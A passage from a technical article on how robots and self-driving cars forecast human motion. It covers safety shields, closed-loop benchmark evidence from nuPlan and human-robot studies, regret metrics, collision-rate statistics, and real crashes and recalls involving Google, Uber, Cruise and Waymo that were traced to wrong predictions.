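Amiri and Hosseinzadeh tested the method with a small wheeled robot and a person moving towards each other. The robot told the two kinds of person apart, and its measure of deviation from the shortest path was 62% higher with the inattentive one. The system ran at 2 Hz and looked only two steps ahead. A car at 50 km/h would travel almost seven metres between updates. Amiri and Hosseinzadeh name the heavy computation as the main obstacle to wider use, since it grows as the robot looks further ahead. They think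 other planners that model human behaviour have the same problem, including the one by Fridovich-Keil and colleagues.

### Planning around the emergency brake

Many robots have a separate safety system, or shield, that overrides the planner just before a situation becomes dangerous. The shield is designed for the worst the person could do, so it doesn't depend on the forecast. An ordinary planner doesn't account for the shield. It chooses a route that looks efficient, the shield interrupts with hard braking, and the trip is much worse than planned.

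*SHARP* (Hu, Nakamura and Fisac, 2021) includes the shield in the planner's calculation. Suppose a car wants to overtake a driver who is drifting between lanes. Overtaking now costs 0, waiting costs 1, and an override by the shield adds 20. The chance of an override is 10% if the car overtakes now and 1% if it waits. A planner that ignores the shield would overtake now. Including the shield brings the expected cost to 2 for overtaking now and 1.2 for waiting, so the planner waits.

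To estimate these chances, the planner uses the same kind of belief about β as Fisac's quadcopter, and a belief about which lane the driver wants. It also accounts for how these beliefs will change with new observations. It considers a tree of possible futures with at most 70 points, and favours branches that lead to clearly different outcomes over the most probable ones. Solving the problem took 60 milliseconds on average on a laptop, within the simulation's 0.2-second time step.

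Hu and colleagues tested it on overtaking and at a junction, each with 50 recorded drivers from Waymo's motion dataset. On average, it performed at least 16% better than a planner with the same shield and forecasts that simply penalised getting too close. It also did better in 50 simulated runs with a driver who reacted to the car, although it assumes drivers don't react.

In this arrangement, an overconfident forecast makes the trip slower or less comfortable, but the shield still prevents the collision. This protection works only if the car observes the other driver's position and actions accurately and the shield assumes the right limits on what people can do. A shield also needs space, so it may keep the car out of a dense lane, as a worst-case planner would.

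### Why the warning often comes too late

Neither β nor the attention estimate can change until the person does something that the competing models predict differently. Someone about to step off the kerb looks exactly like someone walking along it. An inattentive pedestrian still far from the robot takes the same steps as an attentive one, so both of Amiri and Hosseinzadeh's plans predict them equally well and the odds don't change. The problem is worse with β, because every ordinary step increases the robot's trust in the forecast. The quadcopter will therefore fly closest to a person who has behaved predictably up to that moment.

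After a surprising movement, the robot has little time to react. Suppose a car at 50 km/h is coming up behind a cyclist riding at 18 km/h, and she swings into its path. The car needs about half a second to observe two surprising movements, replan and build up brake pressure. It then brakes at 8 metres per second squared. To avoid hitting her, it must have been at least 9.4 metres behind her when she began to swing. Even if it could detect the swing and brake instantly, it would need 4.9 metres.

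The same car approaching at 30 km/h would need only 2.4 metres, including the half-second delay. Slowing down before the pass therefore helps more than a perfect detector would, but the car must do so while the cyclist is still riding straight. The reason to slow down must therefore come from something the planner already has, such as a forecast that includes rare swerves, a cost function that gives them enough weight, or a shield that allows for them.

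## Testing whether a forecast makes the plan better

Every repair described so far uses computing time, requires data or reduces speed, so an engineer needs to know whether it improves the driving. The easiest check is to measure the forecaster's displacement error on recordings. This is an open-loop test, because the robot's decisions cannot change what happens. In a closed-loop test, the robot acts on its forecast, and its actions affect what it observes next.

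A low error in the open-loop test doesn't mean the robot will drive well, because displacement error doesn't distinguish harmless errors from dangerous ones, and recorded people can't react to the robot. The forecast may also take too long to compute.

### Eight forecasters in a driving simulator

In *What Truly Matters in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving?* (2023), Tran, Wu and colleagues measured how far the two kinds of test disagree. They chose ten forecasters, from a constant-velocity model to large neural networks, and used eight of them to drive a simulated car, because the other two were too slow. The simulator, SUMMIT, fills real road maps with dense traffic of cars, cyclists and pedestrians.

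In each experiment, each forecaster was run for 50 scenes with each of two planners, which controlled only the car's speed. RVO is a simple planner that picks a velocity to avoid the predicted trajectories and ignores uncertainty. DESPOT searches a tree of possible futures and allows for uncertainty. The driving score was the average of three measures, each rescaled from 0 to 1: how rarely the car came within a metre of another road user, its average speed, and how smoothly it accelerated.

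The researchers trained and tested the forecasters on recordings from the same simulator, so a difference between real and simulated traffic can't explain the results. They found no significant link between a forecaster's error on the recordings and the driving score. With DESPOT, the car tended to drive better when it used forecasters with larger errors. The researchers then measured each forecaster's error while the car was driving, by comparing its forecasts with what the surrounding road users went on to do. Lower error measured this way went with better driving under both planners.

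A perfect link would have a correlation of −1, because lower error should go with a higher score. Tran and colleagues tabulate the total disparity between recorded error and driving, and how much of it disappears when they measure the error during driving. If the total is the distance from −1, as it appears to be, the correlations are:

| Where they measured the error | RVO | DESPOT |
| --- | --- | --- |
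| On recordings | 0.00 | +0.65 |
| While driving | −0.77 | −0.51 |

Eight forecasters are too few to estimate these correlations precisely. The standard 95% confidence interval around −0.51 runs from about −0.9 to +0.3. The stronger correlation also doesn't prove that better forecasts caused the better driving. A car that keeps its distance and brakes gently may make the traffic around it easier to predict, so good driving could itself lower the forecast error. An engineer who has set up a closed-loop test can measure the driving directly anyway.

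Computing time mattered a great deal for DESPOT, which uses many forecasts for each decision. The table shows its driving score when it had to plan in real time and when the simulator gave it ten or thirty times as long.

| Forecaster | Seconds per forecast | Real time | 10 times as long | 30 times as long |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Constant velocity | 0.001 | 0.753 | 0.771 | 0.761 |
| Constant acceleration | 0.001 | 0.739 | 0.774 | 0.779 |
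| LSTM (a small network) | 0.010 | 0.644 | 0.753 | 0.766 |
| HiVT (a larger network) | 0.024 | 0.616 | 0.730 | 0.753 |
| Nearest recorded trajectories | 0.224 | 0.526 | 0.648 | 0.692 |

In a thirtieth of a second, the planner can get about 33 forecasts from the constant-velocity model but only one from HiVT. In a full second, it can get about 40 from HiVT, and most of the difference in driving disappears. Both computer speeds and the size of forecasting networks have increased since 2023, so the only way to know how forecasting speed affects a particular robot's driving is to test on the computer it will carry.

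### Five forecasts in a room with two people

Simulated road users follow a model of behaviour, which may be wrong. Stratton and colleagues tested the five forecast sources and the single planner described earlier with real people. Their analysis covers 80 participants, who worked in pairs. Half were at the University of Michigan with a slim 25-kilogram robot, and half were at LAAS-CNRS in Toulouse with a 227-kilogram one. Each pair did five trials of about three and a half minutes, one for each forecast source, in an order that varied between pairs.

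The researchers counted how many goals the robot and each person completed per second. They also measured unnecessary turning and average acceleration, and participants filled in questionnaires about discomfort and workload after each trial. For team productivity, the researchers averaged each person's rate with the robot's. The average displacement errors were:

| Forecast | Michigan (m) | Toulouse (m) |
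| --- | --- | --- |
| People stand still | 1.44 | 1.25 |
| Constant velocity | 1.15 | 0.93 |
| Learned network | 1.20 | 1.09 |
| Cooperative model | 1.51 | 0.95 |

Lower error went with lower productivity for the people and for the team at both sites. People moved more smoothly when the error was lower, but they didn't report significantly less discomfort or workload. Their paths became more direct in Michigan and less direct in Toulouse.

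Part of the explanation is that forecasts with the same displacement error can be wrong in different ways. Stratton and colleagues grouped forecasts whose displacement errors were within five centimetres of each other, and found that errors in speed and directness still varied widely within each group. If a forecast underestimates someone's speed, the robot may try to cross in front of her and end up blocking her path. If it overestimates her speed by the same amount, the robot might only wait.

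The constant-velocity forecast had the lowest error at both sites, but participants made the most positive comments about the robot that used the learned network. That robot accelerated more gently, and people moved more smoothly around it than around the robots that used the two simplest forecasts.

However, even the best of these forecasts was wrong by 93 centimetres on average, in a room 3.5 metres wide. The study is strong evidence that when forecasts are this inaccurate, choosing the one with the lowest displacement error doesn't help. It can't show what a robot would gain from a forecast accurate to 20 centimetres.

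### When people don't make room

The cooperative model assumes that people and robots share the work of avoiding each other. Stratton and colleagues tested this assumption with a responsibility score, which is positive when someone's movement helps avoid a coming collision, zero when it makes no difference, and negative when it makes the collision more direct.

| Site | Robot towards people | People towards robot |
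| --- | --- | --- |
| Michigan | 0.03 | −0.04 |
| Toulouse | 0.18 | 0.02 |

At both sites, the robot did significantly more than the people to avoid collisions. In Michigan, people's average score was slightly negative, meaning they moved towards a collision. These averages don't show the share of encounters in which people failed to cooperate. People could also score negatively without being difficult, because the Michigan robot sometimes got stuck beside a workstation and they reached around it to place their blocks.

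The cooperative model's error was much larger in Michigan, where people cooperated less. Stratton and colleagues suspect that the smaller robot there was easier to ignore, but the two groups of participants also differed, so the study can't isolate the effect of size. A developer who plans to rely on people making room should measure whether they do so for that robot.

### How ignoring people made the robot efficient

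When the robot didn't perceive people at all, it completed more goals per second than with any of the forecasts, and took straighter paths. Team productivity was also higher than with the learned network or the cooperative model. The robot never slowed down or swerved for anyone, so people had to avoid it, which they could do because it moved slowly enough for anyone to step aside.

The team score can hide this transfer of effort because it counts the robot's rate once for each person. Suppose the robot completes 0.02 more goals per second and each of the two people completes 0.015 fewer. The average of each person's rate and the robot's rises by 0.0025, so team productivity appears to improve, even though the three together complete 0.01 fewer goals per second.

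Participants reported more discomfort with this robot than with the one that used the learned network. Across all the trials, people walked faster when the robot took longer detours. In Toulouse, they took less direct paths when the robot moved faster, and they reported more discomfort when it moved faster and more directly. However, people moved most smoothly around the robot that ignored them, and some found it more predictable, probably because it never gave way. The correlations combine all five conditions, so they suggest that people were worse off when the robot moved more efficiently, but they don't show exactly how much this robot affected them.

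### A simple planner does well on nuPlan

The nuPlan benchmark contains 1,300 hours of recorded driving and simulates 15-second scenes. Its open-loop score compares the planner's own trajectory over eight seconds with the human driver's. The closed-loop score covers collisions, progress, comfort and traffic rules, and a collision that is the car's fault usually reduces the scene's score to zero. Depending on the version of the closed-loop test, the other vehicles either replay their recorded motion or respond using the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a simple formula for following the vehicle ahead.

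Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023) found in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* that the planners that best matched human trajectories often drove poorly.

| Planner | Open loop | Closed loop, replayed traffic | Closed loop, IDM traffic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PDM-Open (learned) | 86 | 50 | 54 |
| Urban Driver (learned) | 82 | 53 | 50 |
| PlanCNN (learned) | 64 | 73 | 72 |
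| IDM (rules) | 38 | 76 | 77 |
| PDM-Closed (rules) | 42 | 93 | 92 |

PDM-Open has the best open-loop score although it receives no information about other road users, only the centre line of its route and the car's recent motion. In a closed loop, its small errors build up, and the car can leave the road. IDM can choose a different lane from the human driver, which gives it a poor open-loop score even if it drives safely.

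PDM-Closed is a very simple nominal planner. It assumes that everyone else keeps a constant velocity, and combines five target speeds with three positions across the lane to generate 15 candidate trajectories. It then simulates and scores each one, and brakes hard if the best is likely to collide within two seconds. When Dauner and colleagues removed the forecast, the planner's score in IDM traffic fell from 92 to 86. Even a crude forecast therefore helped, but this comparison doesn't show how much a more accurate one would add.

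PDM-Closed also had some help from the benchmark, because it scores its candidates with a formula much like nuPlan's grading formula and builds on the same driver model that controls the responding traffic. *Towards learning-based planning* (2024), a paper on the nuPlan benchmark, warns that sharing this driver model may give the plain IDM planner an unfair advantage. But the shared model can't fully explain PDM-Closed's results, because it did just as well when the other vehicles replayed recordings.

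### Changing the traffic changes the ranking

*nuPlan-R* (Peng, Yao and colleagues, 2025) replaced the IDM traffic with vehicles controlled by a learned model. These vehicles can change lanes, edge around obstacles and give way at junctions. The planners' ranking changed on a set of difficult scenes.

| Driver | IDM traffic | Learned traffic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| PDM-Closed (rules) | 75.19 | 67.33 |
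| PlanTF (learned) | 60.34 | 73.41 |
| Diffusion-Planner (learned) | 68.83 | 75.70 |
| Replay of the human driver | 68.80 | 85.85 |

The human driver's recorded trajectory (last row) scores only 69 in IDM traffic, probably because the simulated vehicles don't make room for it as the real ones did. This is a reason to distrust the older results. On randomly chosen scenes, PDM-Closed kept its lead even in the learned traffic, scoring 90.62 to Diffusion-Planner's 88.46.

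The new traffic may favour the learned planners, though. Only the vehicles that interact most with the car respond to it. The rest replay their recordings, which suits a planner that imitates the recorded driver. The traffic model is also similar in design to Diffusion-Planner. The benchmark may therefore have replaced one shared assumption with another, and a lead in only one kind of traffic is weak evidence that a planner is better.

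*Mosaic* (Le Large, Steiner and colleagues, 2026) combines the two approaches. Its system runs PDM-Closed alongside a mostly learned planner called FlowDrive\*, rejects any plan predicted to cause a collision within two seconds, and carries out the best remaining plan. On nuPlan, it scored 95.56 with replayed traffic and 94.18 with IDM traffic. On the more difficult interPlan, it scored 54.10, compared with 41.23 for PDM-Closed. Nie and colleagues reported almost 70 for PDM-Closed on interPlan, so scores from different papers may not be comparable.

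Le Large and colleagues also examined all 16 collisions that the benchmark counted as their car's fault in 1,118 scenes with IDM traffic. Ten came from flaws in the benchmark, such as scenes that begin mid-collision. The other vehicle was at fault in two more, and the remaining four came from the limits of the constant-velocity forecast and from noise in the perception data. Even a perfect forecast could therefore have prevented only about four collisions. The ordinary nuPlan scenes are now too easy to show whether one forecaster makes a good planner safer than another does, so a developer would need harder scenes to compare forecasters.

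### Scoring errors by their effect on the plan

An engineer can also keep the recordings but count only the errors that led to a worse decision. Nakamura, Tian and Bajcsy (2024), in *Not All Errors Are Made Equal*, do this with regret, which compares the plan the robot carried out with the best plan in hindsight. Written as a cost, it is

regret = c(ξ_R, ξ_H) − min over ξ of c(ξ, ξ_H)

where ξ_R is what the robot did, ξ_H is what the people did, and ξ runs over the plans the robot could have chosen. In the cyclist example, a car that waits behind a cyclist who rides straight has a regret of 10 − 1 = 9. If it passes close and she swings out a metre, the regret is 200 − 4 = 196. If the forecast is wrong about a pedestrian on the far side of a fence, the regret is zero, however large the displacement error.

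Nakamura and colleagues compared regret with displacement error on 96 simulated 20-second driving scenes. The 20 scenes with the highest regret and the 20 with the highest displacement error overlapped by only 35%. One scene had a high displacement error mainly because the forecaster kept predicting that a faraway car would change lanes, which made no difference to the robot.

Regret depends on the scale of the costs, which may not mean the same thing in every scene. In one example, the robot collided with a stopped truck because it expected the truck to move off. In another, it swerved sharply to avoid traffic. The regrets were almost equal, at 11.4 and 11.7. The researchers therefore also convert costs to probabilities,

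P(ξ) = exp(−c(ξ, ξ_H)) / Σ exp(−c(ξ′, ξ_H))

where the sum runs over all the candidate plans ξ′. The new regret is the probability of the best plan minus the probability of the one the robot carried out. This gives 0.56 for the collision and 0.34 for the swerve. In practice, the two versions of regret picked out 95% of the same scenes. The second version is most useful for planners that have no explicit cost, such as networks that generate trajectories directly.

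The researchers then used regret to choose training data. They retrained the forecaster on 20 scenes at a time and tested it on others.

| Scenes used for retraining | Collision cost in high-regret test scenes |
| --- | --- |
| None | 10.8 |
| 20 with the lowest regret | 7.5 |
| 20 at random | 7.2 |
| 20 with the highest regret | 3.8 |
| All 76 | 1.2 |

In the three high-regret test scenes, choosing training scenes by regret almost halved the collision cost compared with choosing them at random, while the displacement error differed by only about three centimetres. With so few test scenes, the size of the benefit is very uncertain. A team that can train on every scene should probably do that.

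Regret can also penalise a good decision. If the cyclist has a 2% chance of swinging out, the car should pass wide, yet this has a regret of 3 whenever she rides straight. Averaging over many encounters ranks the plans correctly, with an average regret of 2.94 for passing wide and 3.92 for passing close. A list of the scenes with the highest regret will still contain some where the robot was unlucky, so an engineer should check what the forecaster predicted before calling any of them a forecasting failure.

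The calculation also assumes that people would have moved in the same way whatever the robot did. Other planning-aware measures make the same assumption when they use fixed recordings, including those that measure how much a forecast error changes the plan and those that give more weight to errors about road users who affect the plan. Tran and colleagues tried counting only the road users who might affect the car's plan. This improved the correlation with driving performance by 0.17 for RVO and 0.20 for DESPOT, much less than the 0.77 and 1.16 they gained by measuring the error while the car was driving. Planning-aware measures are useful for finding scenes to study, but they can't replace a closed-loop test.

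### A test procedure

An engineer can start by logging and comparing the predicted and actual costs of each plan the robot carries out. The robot replaces most plans after a fraction of a second, so the comparison should cover only the part it carried out, or use a sample of plans that it follows to the end. The comparison must use the plans the robot chose, because the planner tends to choose those whose costs it has underestimated. If the average actual cost is clearly higher than the average predicted cost, the planner systematically underestimates the cost of the plans it chooses.

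This comparison takes many trials when rare events cause most of the cost. For a car that passes close to cyclists who swing out 2% of the time, it takes about 330 passes to estimate the average cost to within 3, the size of the gap in the original example. The comparison also gives little information about where the problem lies. Nakamura and colleagues tried an earlier method that flags a scene when the result is much worse than predicted, and it flagged all 96 scenes. They suspect that the simulated drivers behaved too differently from those in the training data. That is a useful warning about the forecaster, but the engineer still needs a measure such as regret to decide which scenes to look at first.

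Next, the engineer should replace the forecaster with a constant-velocity forecast and repeat the test with the same planner, cost function, scenes and computer. The planner has to run in real time, or a slow forecaster will look better than it is. A run without any forecast shows whether forecasting helps at all. With replayed traffic, the engineer can also give the planner the recorded future as a perfect forecast. If the planner does little better with it than with the constant-velocity forecast, a better forecaster won't help much in those scenes, and the engineer should improve the planner or find harder scenes.

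The tests should include people who respond to the robot and people who don't. Dauner and colleagues consider replayed traffic too aggressive, because it drives on as if the robot weren't there, and IDM traffic too passive. A forecaster that improves the driving in both kinds of traffic is more likely to help on a real road than one that improves it in only one kind. The report should give separate results for each, because an average could hide a failure in one of them. After that, the robot needs trials with real people at a safe speed, since they may not behave like any of the simulated road users.

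Every table of results should report delay as well as collisions, since a robot that never moves will have no collisions. The delay to other people should have its own column. Otherwise, a robot that makes everyone step aside will look efficient, as the one that ignored people did in Michigan and Toulouse.

Finally, the report should state what a clean record shows. If the chance of a collision in each trial is p, the chance of no collisions in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this 5%:

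(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

After 100 trials without a collision, the true collision rate could still be about 3%. The same rule applies to other failures. Chiva Gil and colleagues had no deadlocks in 30 runs at a T-junction, so the true deadlock rate could still be almost 10%. With one collision in n trials, the upper bound on the collision rate rises to about 4.7/n.

The trials have to be independent and resemble the robot's working conditions. A thousand passes around the same ten volunteers provide much less evidence than a thousand passes around different people, and scenes that the engineers used to tune the planner don't count. To show that a car hits fewer than one in a million of the cyclists it passes, a company would need about three million passes without a collision. If it then changed the forecaster, it could no longer assume that the old results applied to the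 car.

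## Road accidents and recalls traced to wrong predictions

Investigators and developers have attributed several collisions on public roads at least partly to a wrong forecast. The table lists five incidents in which, according to an official report or the developer, the vehicle wrongly predicted what another road user would do. The last column gives the mechanism that best fits each incident.

| Incident | What the vehicle predicted | What happened | Mechanism |
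| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Google car, February 2016 | An approaching bus would yield | The bus kept going | Assumed reaction |
| Uber test car, March 2018 | An object would stay still or move along its lane | A pedestrian walked across the road | Unrepresented kind of road user |
| Cruise car, June 2022 | An oncoming car would turn right | It went straight on | Wrong single future |
| Cruise car, March 2023 | A bus ahead would keep moving | The bus slowed down | Forecast not revised in time |
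| Two Waymo cars, December 2023 | Not disclosed | A tow truck pulled a pickup along at an angle | Unrepresented kind of road user |

### Expecting a bus to make room

On 14 February 2016, a Google car in Mountain View, California, moved to the right-hand side of a wide lane to prepare for a turn, but sandbags blocked its path. It stopped, let some vehicles pass, then steered back towards the centre of the lane at about 2 mph and hit the side of a bus that was approaching from behind at 15 mph. According to *Scenes from the streets* (2016), an account by the Google project that became Waymo, the car had detected the bus but predicted that it would yield because the car was ahead of it.

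The test driver had been watching the bus in the mirror and also expected it to slow or stop. A human supervisor who makes the same wrong forecast as the software gives little protection. The forecast was optimistic given the gap in front of the bus, which Associated Press' *Video shows Google self-driving car hit bus* (2016) reports was not much more than a car's length.

Insurance Journal's *Google Takes Partial Blame After Self-Driving Car Hit Bus* (2016), which draws on Google's filing with California regulators, reports that the collision, which injured no one, happened three seconds after the car and driver predicted that the bus would let them in. In those three seconds, the bus would have covered about 20 metres and the car less than three.

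At 2 mph, a car can stop within about 20 centimetres, so edging out could have been a sound contingency plan, provided the car stopped if the bus didn't slow down. But the car hit the side of the bus, so the front had already passed and the bus clearly wasn't yielding. The published accounts don't explain why the car kept moving. A late revision of the forecast probably also contributed.

Google's engineers studied the incident and thousands of variations on it in a simulator. They then changed the software to treat buses and other large vehicles as less likely to yield. Even a small change in that probability can change the car's decision. If waiting for a bus has a cost of 1 and a collision has a cost of 100, the car should pull out only when the chance that the bus yields is above 99%.

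### Road users missing from the model

The fatal Uber crash is much better documented. On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car with an operator in the driver's seat was travelling at about 45 mph in Tempe, Arizona. It hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (NTSB, 2019), the US accident investigation agency's report, reconstructs how the software classified her and where it predicted she would go.

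| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stays still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stays still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown | Alternates between staying still and moving along that lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stays still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the car's left |
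| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stays still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, directly in its path |

The software predicted an object's path from its likely goal and previous positions, but it didn't include crossing the road as a goal for pedestrians away from a crosswalk. It also discarded an object's previous positions whenever it reclassified the object. Until 1.2 seconds before impact, each time the software reclassified the pedestrian, it predicted that she would stay still. When it continued to classify her as a vehicle or bicycle for a little longer, it predicted that she would travel along the lane.

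Until 1.2 seconds before impact, the software never predicted that she would cross the car's path, so its forecast was wrong for 4.4 seconds. For more than half of that time, the car could still have stopped. From 45 mph, it needed about 42 metres to stop within Uber's normal braking limits, ignoring any delay in the brakes. It was still about 48 metres away when the software first classified her as a bicycle, 2.6 seconds before impact.

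Operators told the investigators that they routinely encountered people crossing away from a crosswalk on these roads, and Uber trained its operators to look out for them. So the problem was that the designers hadn't included this behaviour, not that the recordings lacked examples of it, as they did with the cyclist's swerve. Even a constant-velocity forecast would probably have predicted the crossing if the software had kept the pedestrian's previous positions.

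The braking logic then used up most of the remaining time. Uber defined an emergency as a situation that required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or braking force that built up faster than a set limit. In an emergency, the software delayed braking for one second while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. Uber had added this delay because of concerns about false alarms. If braking within those limits still could not prevent a collision after that second, the software sounded an alert and began to slow the car gradually, instead of braking as hard as it could to reduce the impact. The car hit the pedestrian at 39 mph.

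Removing the delay alone would have reduced the car's speed by only about 8 mph over 1.2 seconds of braking, because of the limit on how fast braking could build up. Uber later raised that limit fourfold, which would roughly double the reduction to 16 mph with the same maximum braking.

The car also had Volvo's own emergency braking system, which didn't depend on Uber's forecast, but it was inactive whenever Uber's software was driving. The two companies considered the systems incompatible, partly because their radars used the same frequencies. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement. Its system avoided the collision in 17 of them and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three, although the simulation assumed perfect sensors.

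The operator looked down about six seconds before impact and looked up about one second before. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the collision or make it less severe. It gave the probable cause as her failure to monitor the road and the system because her phone distracted her. It also listed contributing factors, including Uber's inadequate risk assessment, its poor oversight of operators, and the pedestrian's decision to cross there. In its findings, the NTSB described the wrong prediction as a known type of limitation whose risk Uber had not managed adequately.

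When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, its software could predict that a pedestrian would cross outside a crosswalk, and it kept an object's previous positions when it reclassified the object. Uber also removed the one-second delay, kept Volvo's emergency braking active, put two people in each car and limited tests to 25 mph. NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* describes a simulation in which Uber ran newer software on the sensor data from the crash. According to Uber, the software recognised the pedestrian 88 metres away and began braking more than four seconds before the original time of impact. This suggests that the changes addressed the prediction failures in the Tempe crash, but not necessarily other behaviour that the software doesn't predict.

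On 11 December 2023, a tow truck in Phoenix was pulling a pickup backwards and at an angle, so that the pickup stuck out into the next lane. A Waymo car approaching from behind in that lane hit the pickup. The tow truck didn't stop, and several minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2024) describes both collisions as low-speed contacts without injuries, and says that the software may incorrectly predict the motion of a vehicle towed in this way.

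Waymo (2024) attributed the error to a "persistent orientation mismatch" between the tow truck and the pickup, but didn't disclose the predicted path. The software may have predicted that the pickup would move in the direction its wheels or body pointed, as an ordinary vehicle would, and so leave the lane.

The recall report also does not say how long the error lasted, but it may have been many seconds, because the cars and the pickup were travelling in the same direction at similar speeds. A car closing at 2 metres per second, for example, takes ten seconds to close a 20-metre gap. The car would have had time to replan repeatedly, unless the speeds were similar only because the car had just braked.

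The second collision shows how a fleet can repeat a mistake, since every car with the same software was likely to make the same wrong forecast if it met that truck. Waymo called such an encounter exceptionally rare. It began installing a fix on 20 December and had updated all 444 affected vehicles by 12 January.

### Holding on to an outdated forecast

On 23 March 2023, a driverless Cruise car in San Francisco ran into the back of an articulated bus that had just pulled out of a stop in front of it. According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), the car at first detected both sections of the bus, but the rear section hid the front one as the bus moved into the car's lane. The software kept predicting that the front section was moving forward and that the rear section would follow it. But the bus was slowing down, and the car braked too late.

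The car's sensors could no longer detect the front section of the bus, which was a perception problem, but the rear section was directly ahead. The rear section slowed, which was evidence against the forecast, but the software gave more weight to how it expected the front section to move. Checking the forecast against the bus's actual motion, as the quadcopter did with its own forecast, might have caught the error.

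The recall report says that the fault could occur if the bus slowed within a few seconds of its front section disappearing from view. It doesn't say how late the car braked. When two vehicles travel at the same speed and brake equally hard, the gap between them shrinks by that speed multiplied by the rear vehicle's delay in braking. At 30 km/h, if a wrong prediction delays braking by one second, the gap shrinks by 8.3 metres. Claims Journal (2023) reports moderate damage to the car and no injuries.

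Cruise had introduced the fault in a software release on 12 January. All 300 of its affected systems ran with it for about ten weeks before the collision, and any tests of earlier versions could not have revealed it. Cruise installed a fix two days after the crash and determined that the same situation would not recur.

### Braking for a turn that didn't happen

Nine months earlier, on 3 June 2022, a driverless Cruise car was turning left across a junction as an oncoming car approached in a lane reserved for buses and right turns, at about 40 mph in a 25 mph zone. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2022) says the software predicted the other car would turn right into the Cruise car's path, and braked hard to avoid a front-end collision. The other car then left the turning lane, went straight on and hit the right rear of the Cruise car.

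A right turn was likely given the car's lane, but less likely at its speed. Taking a corner with a radius of 15 metres at 40 mph would require a sideways acceleration of about 21 metres per second squared, roughly twice what ordinary tyres can provide, so the driver would first have had to brake sharply. The recall report doesn't say whether the software took this into account, or for how long it predicted the turn.

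Braking may have been the right decision despite the collision. Suppose a front-end collision costs 100, a rear collision costs 50, and the car avoids both by braking if the other driver turns and by continuing if he doesn't. Braking then has the lower expected cost whenever the chance of a turn is above one in three. Cruise maintains that its car had to choose between two risks and chose the one less likely to lead to a serious collision. If so, the software may have considered more than one future, even though the recall report describes a single prediction.

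According to the police report, the other driver was most at fault. Cruise still disabled these left turns across its fleet and reduced the area where its cars drove. On 6 July it released an update that improved predictions in similar conditions, and it gradually brought the turns back. Cruise said the updated software would have chosen a different path and avoided the collision.

The Zoox recall of 2025, which concerned vehicles edging out of driveways, fits the same mechanism.

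### What the documents leave out

Only the documents on the Tempe crash describe the form of the forecast. The NTSB says that Uber's software generated several possible trajectories for each object, but the NTSB's timeline lists only one predicted path at a time. If none of those trajectories crossed the road in front of the car, a planner that averaged over or branched on them would still have failed to anticipate the pedestrian crossing. The software changed its plan when a predicted path intersected the car's own. This may have been a simple rule rather than the minimisation of an expected cost, so even in the best-documented case, it's unclear whether the car had a nominal planner in the strict sense.

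The other accounts come mainly from the companies whose cars were involved, and those companies also decided which errors to call prediction errors. The Cruise car's collision with the bus could equally be an example of poor tracking, since the software was wrong about what the bus's front section was already doing. Most of the incidents fit more than one mechanism. In Tempe, for example, the missing goal and the discarded positions both contributed, and fixing either might have prevented the collision.

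Five incidents can't show how often wrong forecasts cause collisions, because collisions with a known prediction error are a small and unrepresentative part of the record. Uber's test cars had 37 other crashes and incidents in autonomous mode between September 2016 and March 2018. In 33 of them, another vehicle hit the Uber car, 25 times from behind. A wrong forecast could have contributed to some of these if the car braked unnecessarily, but the NTSB report doesn't include whether this happened. Forecasts that only make a car wait too long are unlikely to appear in any crash record.

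Cruise counted one such incident in more than 123,560 driverless left turns across oncoming traffic, so the 95% upper bound on the rate is about one in 26,000 turns. This estimate covers only one manoeuvre, and Cruise defined the type of incident after the crash.
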